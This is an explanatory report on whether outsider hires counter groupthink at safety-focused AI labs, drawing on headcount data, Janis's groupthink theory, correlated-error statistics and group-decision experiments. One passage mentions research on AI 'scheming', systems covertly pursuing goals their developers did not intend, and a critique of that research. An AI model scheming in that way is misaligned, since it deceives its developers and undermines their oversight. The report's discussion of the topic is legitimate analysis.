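# Whether Outsider Hires Counter Groupthink at Safety-Focused AI Labs

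## Who founded the safety-focused labs and who is joining them now

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. At the end of 2026, the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three had founders who worried early on that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Each now employs thousands of people, and nobody has published a count of how many share that worry. Observers disagree about how newcomers affect these companies. Some fear that staff who would give up money or speed for safety are becoming a minority. Others think that a company made up of people who share the founders' worry makes mistakes they are badly placed to notice, and that it needs people who joined for other reasons.

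A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab whose founders say they set it up largely to reduce the dangers of AI. Anthropic, the clearest example, describes itself as "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance this purpose against its shareholders' financial interests.

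OpenAI fits the definition less well. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and earlier that year Sam Altman, one of its founders, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) remembers OpenAI as a lab that cared mostly about not ending the world and much less about shipping a practical product. Few people would describe it that way now. DeepMind, which three founders started in London in 2010 and Google bought in 2014, fits even less well. Shane Legg, one of the three, said in 2011 that AI was the risk that worried him most this century, but the company's stated aim was to build general intelligence. Most of what outsiders know about the staff of such labs concerns Anthropic.

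### How Anthropic began

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had a safety team before it had a product. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of Nolan's sources add that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman played a part.

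Anthropic recruited from people it knew. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing harm from advanced AI. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reason to do the most good and whose members came to rank AI among the most neglected risks to humanity. Daniela Amodei has since said that she does not identify with the term, but Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the giving pledge of Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation, and three of the movement's largest funders were early investors in Anthropic.

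This report calls these founders and early staff the founding cohort. Most of them shared an AI risk commitment, meaning that before joining they believed advanced AI could cause catastrophe and were willing to give up money or speed because of it. The definition includes this willingness because people can hold the belief without giving anything up. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how the commitment showed in practice. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of any equity to charity and said all the co-founders had made the pledge. After the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on the internal chat that luxury set the wrong tone, and would have preferred rice and beans. Vendrov was a junior employee for a few months in 2022 and 2023 and writes from memory, so the account gives only a limited view of the company.

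Anthropic's founders shared a belief about AI safety and had all worked at OpenAI, but they came from different fields. Dario Amodei trained as a biophysicist, Jack Clark had been a technology journalist, and Daniela Amodei had worked at the payments company Stripe.

### From forty people to 5,300

When Vendrov started in the autumn of 2022, about forty people worked in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that the company began one year, apparently 2023 based on the article's funding totals, with 85 employees and had 300 when the article was written. The increase from forty in the autumn to 85 in January is steep, and Vendrov's figure may leave out people who worked elsewhere. OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 employees over roughly the same months.

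Press figures for Anthropic's headcount in mid-2026 range from 2,500 to about 5,000, a conflict its IPO prospectus resolves. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the prospectus for headcounts of roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but the later number is consistent with other reported figures. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) also gives revenue per employee as $6.6 million over twelve months, which implies revenue of about $35 billion for 5,300 people. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, leaving a plausible figure of just under $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. With 2,500 employees, the same revenue would be about $14 million per employee. In late November,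 Nolan put the headcount at more than 5,000.

Even if nobody had left since the end of 2024, 82% of the staff in September 2026 would have arrived after that date. The 300 people employed in 2023 could make up at most 6% of the staff, and the forty whom Vendrov met less than 1%. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at the company for roughly nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). He inferred this from the company's age and growth, and Anthropic has not disclosed a figure. If the estimate is right, half the staff joined after about February 2026.

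None of this shows what the new employees believe. A company can grow more than a hundredfold and still hire only people who are worried about AI, although at this speed it would surely have trouble finding enough of them.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that junior technical positions now make up a smaller share of the company's openings, and that hiring managers put more weight than before on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise in a particular domain. The study is Anthropic's own and links these changes to the spread of AI agents, which by August worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. A company that hires fewer juniors presumably hires more people who formed their working habits elsewhere. But the shift toward judgment suggests that hiring managers may not be looking mainly for what a specialist from an older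 industry knows.

The founders have kept their votes while their share of the staff has shrunk. Under the terms Anthropic filed in October 2026, its seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Other employees receive a class of stock that votes only on limited matters. After reading the filing closely, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. If so, ordinary employees' views carry some formal weight, in addition to the everyday influence they have by writing the code and running the systems.

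### Two meanings of "outsider"

People who argue about outsiders at AI labs often mean different things by the word. Some mean outsiders by belief, who joined without a commitment to reducing AI risk. Others mean outsiders by industry, who used to work at a bank, a payments firm or a software company. As the table shows, a person can easily be one without being the other. In this report, "outsider hire" means an outsider by belief unless stated otherwise.

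| | Had an AI risk commitment before joining | Had none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Came from AI** | Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic | Typical hire: a machine-learning engineer who likes the technology and wants to build with it |
| **Came from another field** | Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large philanthropic funder and spoke out about AI risk before joining Anthropic in January 2025 | Typical hire: an engineer who kept a payments network running and had given AI catastrophe little thought |

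Karnofsky had once shared a house with Dario Amodei and is married to Daniela Amodei, so he was an outsider only to the industry. Some people fit the top right cell from early on. Vendrov recalls a lunch at which somebody said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk" (existential risk). A teammate disagreed, saying that some of them were there because the technology was cool and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. The founding cohort was therefore not quite uniform, even at forty people, though the pause suggests that most of those at the table had assumed everyone shared the worry about x-risk.

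Senior appointments are the easiest to trace, because the labs announce them. The table gives each person's job at the time of hiring.

| Person | Hired as | Year | Earlier employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Clinton | Chief information security officer, Anthropic | 2023 | Google |
| Mike Krieger | Chief product officer, Anthropic | 2024 | Instagram (co-founder) |
| Krishna Rao | Chief financial officer, Anthropic | 2024 | Fanatics Commerce, Airbnb |
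| Rahul Patil | Chief technology officer, Anthropic | 2025 | Stripe |
| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer, OpenAI | 2024 | Nextdoor, Square |
| Kevin Weil | Chief product officer, OpenAI | 2024 | Planet Labs, Instagram |
| Dane Stuckey | Chief information security officer, OpenAI | 2024 | Palantir |
| Fidji Simo | Chief executive of applications, OpenAI | 2025 | Instacart |

These people are outsiders by industry, but their employment histories can't show whether they are also outsiders by belief. A security engineer at Google, for example, may have worried about AI for a decade. Only three of the eight took jobs in engineering or security, while the rest came to run products, finance or a business division. The "established companies" they came from are mature compared with an AI lab, but that is a low standard. Most are internet and software firms, several of them less than twenty years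 old, and none is an airline or a nuclear operator.

### Three claims about the newcomers

One claim is that newcomers dilute a safety-focused lab's caution by reducing the share of staff who hold it as a norm. This matters if caution depends on many people being ready to slow down a launch or turn away revenue, and the headcount figures show how fast their share could fall. Kedrosky similarly argues that a large number of recent hires could put pressure on a company that presents itself as mission-driven. He adds that early and late joiners may be in very different financial positions, because the later ones received their stock at much higher prices. Nolan cites former employees who say that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. But growth also brings other changes, such as large customers and public shareholders, which could weaken a culture even if the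 staff stayed the same.

Another claim is that a like-minded founding cohort needs a corrective to groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's drive for agreement that keeps it from realistically considering alternatives. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for consent. On this view, the founders read the same authors and formed their concerns in the same circles, so they are likely to make similar mistakes, and someone who never shared their premises is more likely to question plans that rest on them. Vendrov's memoir offers a hint of this. Vendrov felt that the company was not doing what mattered, could not win a single argument about it, and took this as a reason to work harder. But people who are mistaken also lose arguments, and Vendrov describes the leadership as very responsive to criticism.

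People who worry about AI also don't form a single bloc. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over a disagreement, and some of the company's harshest critics share its founders' fear of AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit in September 2026 over safety and joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Coxon and the Amodeis agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about whether to keep building it. Any shared blind spot would therefore have to lie in something common to those who stay at the lab, such as the assumption that a careful company does more good at the frontier than away from it.

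The remaining claim is that engineers from mature industries bring skill in operational discipline, the routine practices such as change control, access limits, incident reviews and on-call duty that keep complex systems reliable and secure. A research group of forty can do without much of this, but not a company with nearly 2,000 customers paying at least $1 million a year, the number Fried reports for Anthropic. Security became pressing even earlier, and believing that AI is dangerous does not teach anyone how to protect model files from spies. Vendrov remembers an FBI agent telling a staff meeting that several foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting the company.

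All three claims can be true because they concern different outcomes: how much risk a lab is willing to run, how well it reasons, and how reliably it carries out its decisions. An engineer who joins from a payments company may be less inclined than the founders to delay a release over a remote risk of catastrophe. She may also point out that a safety plan depends on an unchecked assumption, and fix a year-old flaw in the access controls. She would then have made the lab less cautious in one respect and safer in two others, and the overall effect would depend on the size of each change.

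Dilution and correction both require that newcomers think differently from the founding cohort, continue to do so after they arrive, and have some say in decisions. Both effects shrink if the lab hires only people who already agree, or if new staff soon adopt the lab's prevailing view. Anyone who counts on outsiders to correct the founders therefore has to accept some risk of dilution as well. Operational discipline does not depend on these conditions, because an engineer who comes to share all the founders' fears can still know how to run an incident review.

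## How like-minded groups go wrong

Members of a like-minded group may have doubts but keep quiet about them, which is mostly what Irving Janis's theory of groupthink describes. It may also be that nobody has doubts, because everyone learned from the same sources and makes the same mistakes. Statistical work on correlated error deals with this second problem. A better-run meeting can bring out a doubt only if someone already has it, so hiring people who think differently matters most where the mistakes are shared.

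### Janis's model

Janis set out his theory in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), using cases from American foreign policy. The best known is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961. President Kennedy and his advisers approved a plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had opposed the plan in private memos but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it.

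Janis's model begins with cohesion, meaning that members value the group and want to stay in it. He thought cohesion was dangerous in combination with other conditions, not by itself. These conditions are little contact with outsiders, a leader who announces a preferred option early, no set procedure for comparing options, and members who share a background and an ideology. Stress increases the danger, especially if members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

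People in this position start to want agreement more than a good answer. Janis listed eight symptoms. The group feels invulnerable and takes its morality for granted. Its members explain away warnings together and see their opponents as evil, weak or stupid. They censor themselves, mistake silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects. Some become what Janis called mindguards, who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

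The decision then has defects that an observer could in principle check for. The group considers few options and never settles what it wants to achieve. It neglects the risks of its favourite plan, does not return to options it dropped early, gathers little information, gives most weight to whatever supports the plan, and prepares nothing in case the plan fails. Janis thought these defects made a bad outcome more likely but not certain, since a group that reasons badly can still be lucky.

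Janis also described a case outside government, in a clinic for people trying to give up smoking, where the members had come to agree that heavy smoking was almost impossible to stop. When one man said that he had stopped, the others turned on him. At the next meeting he announced that he was back to two packs a day, and they applauded. Szanto (2017), in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, uses a smoking therapy group as an example of akrasia, the philosophical term for acting or believing against one's own better judgement. Szanto argues that a group can be irrational in this way only if it has something like a single point of view. If conflicting reasons are merely spread across different people, the result is ordinary disagreement. By that standard, a group whose members honestly weigh all they know and still get the answer wrong has made a mistake but has not fallen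 into groupthink.

Most of Janis's remedies change how a group works. The leader asks every member to act as a critic and doesn't state a preference at the start. Separate teams study the same problem, and members discuss it with trusted colleagues outside the group. Someone plays devil's advocate, someone studies what rivals might do, and the group meets once more to air remaining doubts before committing to a decision. Janis also wanted outside experts to attend meetings, a few at a time, and challenge the core members. These experts leave afterwards and don't need the group's approval to keep their jobs, whereas an outsider hire draws a salary, holds stock and works beside the same people for years.

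Janis's main example of overcoming groupthink was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Many of the advisers from the Bay of Pigs took part again, but Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings, had subgroups work out competing plans and brought in outside specialists. If Janis was right about why the group did better this time, the changes in procedure mattered more than the changes in membership.

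### How the model has fared in tests

Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew, and someone who starts from a known failure can usually find a group member who kept quiet. Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*, tried to compare the cases more systematically. Raters read historians' accounts of the decisions and sorted a standard set of statements by how well they described each group. The results broadly matched Janis's judgments about which groups had behaved badly, but gave less support to his explanation of the causes. Faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, but neither cohesion nor an external threat reliably did.

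Laboratory findings are similar. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, Flowers (1977) trained some team leaders to push their own view and others to invite discussion. Teams whose leaders pushed their own view proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends or strangers made no difference. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed the case studies and experiments on groupthink. Esser valued the theory mainly for the research it had provoked, and judged that most of the ideas drawn from it still lacked an adequate test.

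Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, also found little support for the full model. They proposed a narrower one, in which members of a group under threat try to protect a flattering image of the group. In experiments they published with colleagues in 1992, cohesion harmed decisions when combined with a threat to the group's image. This version may suit a safety-focused lab better than the original, since a company that sees itself as the responsible one has an image to protect. Baron (2005), in *So Right It's Wrong*, argued that many of the symptoms also occur in ordinary groups that lack Janis's special conditions. Finding a few of them at an AI lab would therefore be weak evidence that the lab is worse than other companies.

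So cohesion alone predicts little, but cohesion is not the same as like-mindedness, since close friends can disagree and strangers can hold the same opinions. Janis counted similarity of background and ideology among the structural faults, but the finding by Tetlock and colleagues covers those faults together, so we can't tell from it how much similarity contributes on its own. The tests do suggest that leadership and procedure deserve at least as much attention as the group's membership. A lab whose leaders announce their answer first would probably waste much of what an outsider could tell them.

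### When everyone makes the same mistake

Similarity is a problem even in a group where everyone speaks freely. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, start from the statistical result that pooled estimates beat individual ones. Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that their average was closer to the truth than the winning entry. Some people guess too high and others too low, so the errors cancel. Bang and Frith add that errors may be uncorrelated because people draw on different past experience or different new evidence. People with the same experience and evidence therefore gain much less from pooling their estimates.

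Suppose ten people each estimate how many weeks a security upgrade will take. Let s² be the variance of each person's error, which is the average squared miss if nobody leans systematically high or low. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the two people always miss by the same amount. For n people, the variance of the summed errors consists of n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², one for each ordered pair of people. Taking the mean divides the sum by n, and so divides its variance by n²:

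variance of the mean = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The table applies this to several groups. The correlation of 0.5 among insiders is only an illustration; nobody has measured it at an AI lab.

| Group | Variance of the group's mean |
| --- | --- |
| Ten people with unrelated errors | 0.10s² |
| Ten insiders, r = 0.5 | 0.55s² |
| A hundred insiders, r = 0.5 | 0.505s² |
| Eight insiders and two outsiders whose errors are unrelated to anyone's | 0.38s² |
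| Eight insiders and two outsiders whose errors correlate at 0.25 with everyone's | 0.465s² |
| Eight insiders and two outsiders who share the insiders' errors | 0.55s² |

Ten insiders do slightly worse than two people with unrelated errors, whose average has a variance of 0.50s². Hiring more insiders barely helps, because no number of them can bring the variance below 0.50s². In this example, replacing two of the ten with outsiders lowers it to 0.38s², which is better than a hundred insiders would do. The eight remaining insiders form 56 ordered pairs, which contribute 28s² in covariances. Adding the ten individual variances gives 38s², and dividing by 100 gives 0.38s².

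The two outsiders don't have to be very good at the task. The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate, which is unlikely for a newcomer who has never worked on AI. But if the outsiders' errors stay unrelated to everyone else's, the variance of each one's errors can rise to 9.5 times an insider's before the group's plain average gets worse than 0.55s². An outsider's typical error would then be about three times as large as an insider's.

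The gain depends on the outsiders staying different. If their errors come to correlate at 0.25 with everyone else's, half the gain disappears, and at 0.5 all of it does. Having worked elsewhere doesn't guarantee independent errors on every subject. An engineer from a payments company may make independent mistakes about how long an upgrade takes but have picked up her views on AI risk from the same essays as her new colleagues.

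The formula leaves out any bias the whole group shares. If all ten people tend to underestimate a danger by the same amount, so does their average, and adding more people like them would not change that. Replacing two of the ten with unbiased outsiders would reduce the bias by a fifth. But outsiders from consumer software, where companies can often release a product and fix it later, might underestimate the danger even more and so increase the bias.

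It also treats errors in both directions as equally harmful, which they are not when a lab is deciding whether to release a dangerous model. Suppose a disaster would do 100 times as much harm as a delay, so that delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. Ten insiders put the chance at 1.2%, and the lab waits. Replace two of them with newcomers who put it at zero, and the average falls to 0.96%, so the lab goes ahead. This avoids a pointless delay if the newcomers are right, but if the insiders are right, the lab has taken a risk it should have declined, even if its estimate has a lower variance.

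Real groups seldom simply average their members' opinions. Bang and Frith note that people treat rank, seniority and confidence as signs of reliability, and a new hire usually has little rank or seniority. They also report that small groups without time pressure often do well through open discussion, because members hear the evidence behind each opinion and can weigh it accordingly.

### Whether safety-focused labs fit the description

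Some of Janis's conditions are visible from outside. Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, two of them are siblings, and together they control the shareholder vote. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work together, live together and date each other. It also presents, with some sarcasm, AI companies' argument that because the technology could be catastrophic, the good people must build it before the bad people do. That argument reflects the faith in the group's own morality and the low opinion of its rivals that Janis described. It also leaves little hope of a better plan, as in his description of a group under stress.

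But an argument can fit this pattern and still be correct. Rivals might really be less careful. Vendrov's memory of leaders who responded well to criticism is also evidence against directive leadership, though it comes from a company of about forty people. To diagnose groupthink properly, a researcher would need to know which options a lab considered, who objected and how the lab responded, and outsiders rarely see any of that.

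Staff beliefs are better documented. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and the US public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A Korean summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, adds the figures on economic growth, which come from feeding each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model.

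| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

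Park reports samples of 1,334 employees from all departments, who answered an internal poll on 9–12 August, and 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel. The pollster, Morning Consult, weighted the adults' answers to match the population, but the staff figures are unweighted. The staff response rate doesn't seem to be public, but 1,334 is about a quarter of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September and a somewhat larger share of its smaller August workforce.

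With so many employees missing, the 91% could easily be too high. Enthusiasts may have been keener to answer, and sceptics may not have wanted to tell their employer about their doubts. Still, if only half of the missing three-quarters shared the expectation, the figure for the whole company would be about 60%. Employees who were unsure could only skip a question, but the adults could choose "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of them did, depending on the question, and the analysis dropped those answers. Counting them would lower the adults' figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%, so a gap remains even after both corrections.

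Recent arrivals share the expectation. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. Even if all of them were still there, answered the poll and said yes, about 70% of the other respondents must have said yes too, assuming everybody answered the question. Rapid hiring has evidently not produced a staff with the public's view of AI's prospects.

This falls well short of showing groupthink. The question was about what AI will be able to do, not how dangerous it will be, so an engineer who joined because the technology is exciting would say yes as readily as one who joined out of fear. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many employees have an AI risk commitment, and it doesn't show that employees are wrong. The staff and public samples largely agreed about what AI could already do, and in both, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.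 Park reports the study's conclusion that staff and the public differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theory of the labour market.

That explanation is plausible, since Anthropic's employees use frontier models every day, but this shared experience can also make their errors correlated. Thousands of people at the same company are extrapolating from the same models and talking to much the same colleagues, so they will all be right or wrong together, depending on whether progress continues. When the public survey was repeated in September, the figure on the Nobel question rose from 39% to 44%, slightly closer to the staff's view. That is what one would expect if the employees had simply seen the evidence earlier, but a single five-point rise is weak evidence.

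### The charge against AI safety research

The most pointed accusation of groupthink concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Several teams had reported that chimpanzees could use signs much as people use words. Then Herbert Terrace, who led one such project, reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues thought that the ape researchers had read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and they saw the same problems in research on scheming.

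In a passage that Transformer quotes, they link these habits to the people involved. They write that most AI safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, and that worried people may read too much into a system's odd behaviour. Most of the papers also come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. They see an ever-present risk of bias and groupthink. This argument rests on researchers' motives and social ties, and the paper didn't measure either. The complaints about method are stronger, because a reader can check whether an experiment has a proper control without knowing the researcher's motives or social ties. Those complaints concern the evidence available in 2025, and later experiments and incidents need to be judged on their own merits.

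An essay in Transformer applies the point to the whole field. It argues that people worried about existential risk built their own institutions because universities were slow and poorly funded, and so gave up some of the checks that universities provide. Much of the research first appears on the forum LessWrong, without formal peer review. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the essay discloses. An independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team admitted that it was much easier to take someone he already knew.

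The essay's best example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leadership and associated funders. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field, complain that the newcomers keep rediscovering known methods. Whether or not interpretability proves worthwhile, a field will tend to back the same approach many times when the same few people shape its funding, training and hiring. Others then copy a mistake made at the top, much as in the table of insiders above.

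The direction of the labs' shared errors is less clear. Summerfield and colleagues fear that worried researchers exaggerate the danger. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. A lab may have both biases, with alarm in its research teams and optimism in what it publishes. People hired without an AI risk commitment might correct the alarm but reinforce the optimism.

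### Good reasons to agree

People may agree because they share good evidence. Biologists agree about evolution, for example, and nobody proposes hiring doubters to correct them. Established fields expect newcomers to learn the basic results before challenging them. But AI safety has fewer settled results than biology, and some of its main claims are about systems that nobody has built yet. The standard arguments a newcomer reads are therefore less secure than tested findings.

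Those who worried about AI early can add that they were hardly conformists. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Now the field's main training programme is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. These early worriers held an unpopular view for years before much of the profession came to agree, which is close to the opposite of giving in to the majority. Majorities also make correlated errors. Bang and Frith mention the geologists who rejected continental drift for 40 years because of prior theoretical commitments.

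This is a fair reply to anyone who treats an unusual belief as a symptom, but it only goes so far.

 

A person can defy one group while conforming to another, and most people who worried about AI early on had a circle whose approval they valued. Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would advance could still be wrong about how likely a catastrophe is, or about whether founding another AI company makes a catastrophe less likely. Janis's theory is about how groups make decisions, and a group can reach a true conclusion through a flawed process.

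Interviews from before the labs' greatest growth suggest that safety researchers disagreed with each other more than their critics supposed. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven accepted to some degree the usual story that a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the day, while four expected something quite different.

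McLean chose the interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so some of their disagreement comes from how they were selected. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. If that premise is mistaken, they all share the mistake, and their arguments about the details would not expose it. Eight of the interviewees themselves called the field too insular, and four saw too little independent thought. One, Ole Jorgensen, suspected "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring". People who defer without realizing it have no hidden doubts for a devil's advocate to bring out.

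Five of the 17 thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Opinion in parts of the field has since become more negative. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. A lab that wanted someone to challenge its reasons for existing could therefore look among alarmed critics as well as among engineers who have never thought much about the question. The critics would be harder to recruit, because few people apply to a company they think should not exist. An employee who comes to agree with them may well leave, as Coxon did.

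## What a newcomer changes in a group's decision

To stop her colleagues at a safety-focused lab from making a mistake, a new hire who thinks differently has to know or doubt something they don't, say it, and get them to act on it. Psychologists have tested each of these steps, mostly on students who solved a puzzle together in under an hour. In these experiments, newcomers could improve a group's decision, though not mainly by supplying the answer.

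### Facts that only one person knows

Groups are supposed to decide better than individuals because their members know different things. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 how easily groups waste this advantage, using a type of puzzle now called a hidden profile. Some facts are known to all members, and these point to a wrong option. Each member also has a few facts that nobody else has, and these point to the right one. The members can find the right option only by pooling what they know.

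In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) built a hidden-profile puzzle in which a three-person committee chooses an airline pilot from four candidates. Each candidate has ten traits of roughly equal importance, so the committee can simply count strengths and weaknesses.

| | Candidates A, B and D (each) | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- |
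| All three members know | 4 strengths | 1 strength, 3 weaknesses |
| Each member alone also knows | 2 weaknesses | 2 strengths |
| One member's view before the meeting | 4 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| Everything the three know together | 4 strengths, 6 weaknesses | 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses |

C is clearly the best once the committee combines what its members have read. Before the meeting, A, B and D all look better because each member has read about only some of their weaknesses and some of C's strengths. In trials with single readers, 87% of those who saw the full list picked C, compared with 11% of those who saw one member's share.

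Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) reports an experiment in which groups of four students chose a candidate for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate, compared with 18% when the experimenters divided those facts among the members. Several other teams have since replicated the finding.

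Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe two reasons for the failure. First, members often start by comparing preferences and settle on the most popular one, so they hardly discuss the facts. In one group they studied, nobody mentioned a single fact about the candidates. Second, when members do discuss facts, they favour those that everybody knows, because more people can bring them up, and those that support their own preferences.

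Group members may also not fully trust a fact that only one of them knows, because they can't confirm it, and the person who raised it may then not repeat it, according to the National Communication Association, a US scholarly society. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, people may also judge each other more capable when they mention things everyone already knows. Leaders and recognised experts have less need to improve their image this way, and they raise unshared facts more often. A newly hired engineer from a payments company, by contrast, has the most to gain from sounding like everyone else, even though she may be the only person in the room who has seen a particular safeguard fail.

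### What disagreement does to a discussion

The engineer may disagree without having a decisive fact. To test whether disagreement alone helps, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 447 students which pilot they preferred after reading their share of the facts, then formed groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed. In some groups, everyone had read all the facts. Discarding groups with faulty video recordings left 135.

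| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| Facts divided; all members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Facts divided; members disagreed and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Facts divided; members disagreed and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that began in agreement almost always chose badly. Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong, and it helped much more when one member was right. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups in which all three members disagreed with each other, so one dissenter was enough, at least in a group of three.

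Disagreement made people work harder. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that a minority view can improve people's thinking even if it is mistaken, because they start to consider options that neither side had proposed. If an outsider's minority view were right one time in five, the figures in the table would give a success rate of about 33%, compared with 7% in a group that agrees. The disagreement itself would account for 19 of those 26 additional percentage points.

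The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is fairly thin, however. If disagreement made no difference, a gap as large as that between 7% and 26% would still turn up about 4% of the time, just under the customary limit of 5%. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups whose members had received conflicting facts did no better than the others (12% compared with 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that the conflicting facts had not reliably produced conflicting preferences. Their 62% figure may partly reflect ability, since students who picked the best pilot from incomplete facts may already have been better judges.

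Hidden-profile experiments also favour dissent by design, because the experimenters arrange the facts so that most members start out wrong. These experiments can't show how often a dissenter delays or spoils a correct decision. At a lab where the founding cohort is usually right, that harm could be considerable.

### A stranger joins the group

The students choosing a pilot all started together, so none of them was a newcomer. Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009), in *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?*, studied what happens when someone arrives late, using members of fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at American universities whose members often live together. Three students from the same house began discussing a murder mystery, and about five minutes later a fourth joined them, either from their own house or from another. Groups found the murderer 60% of the time when the newcomer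 came from another house, compared with 29% when the newcomer came from their own.

The groups joined by an outsider performed better, but they were less confident in their performance and rated their discussion as less effective than the groups joined by an insider did. A lab that asked its teams how well they worked together could therefore conclude that outsiders were doing harm when they were helping.

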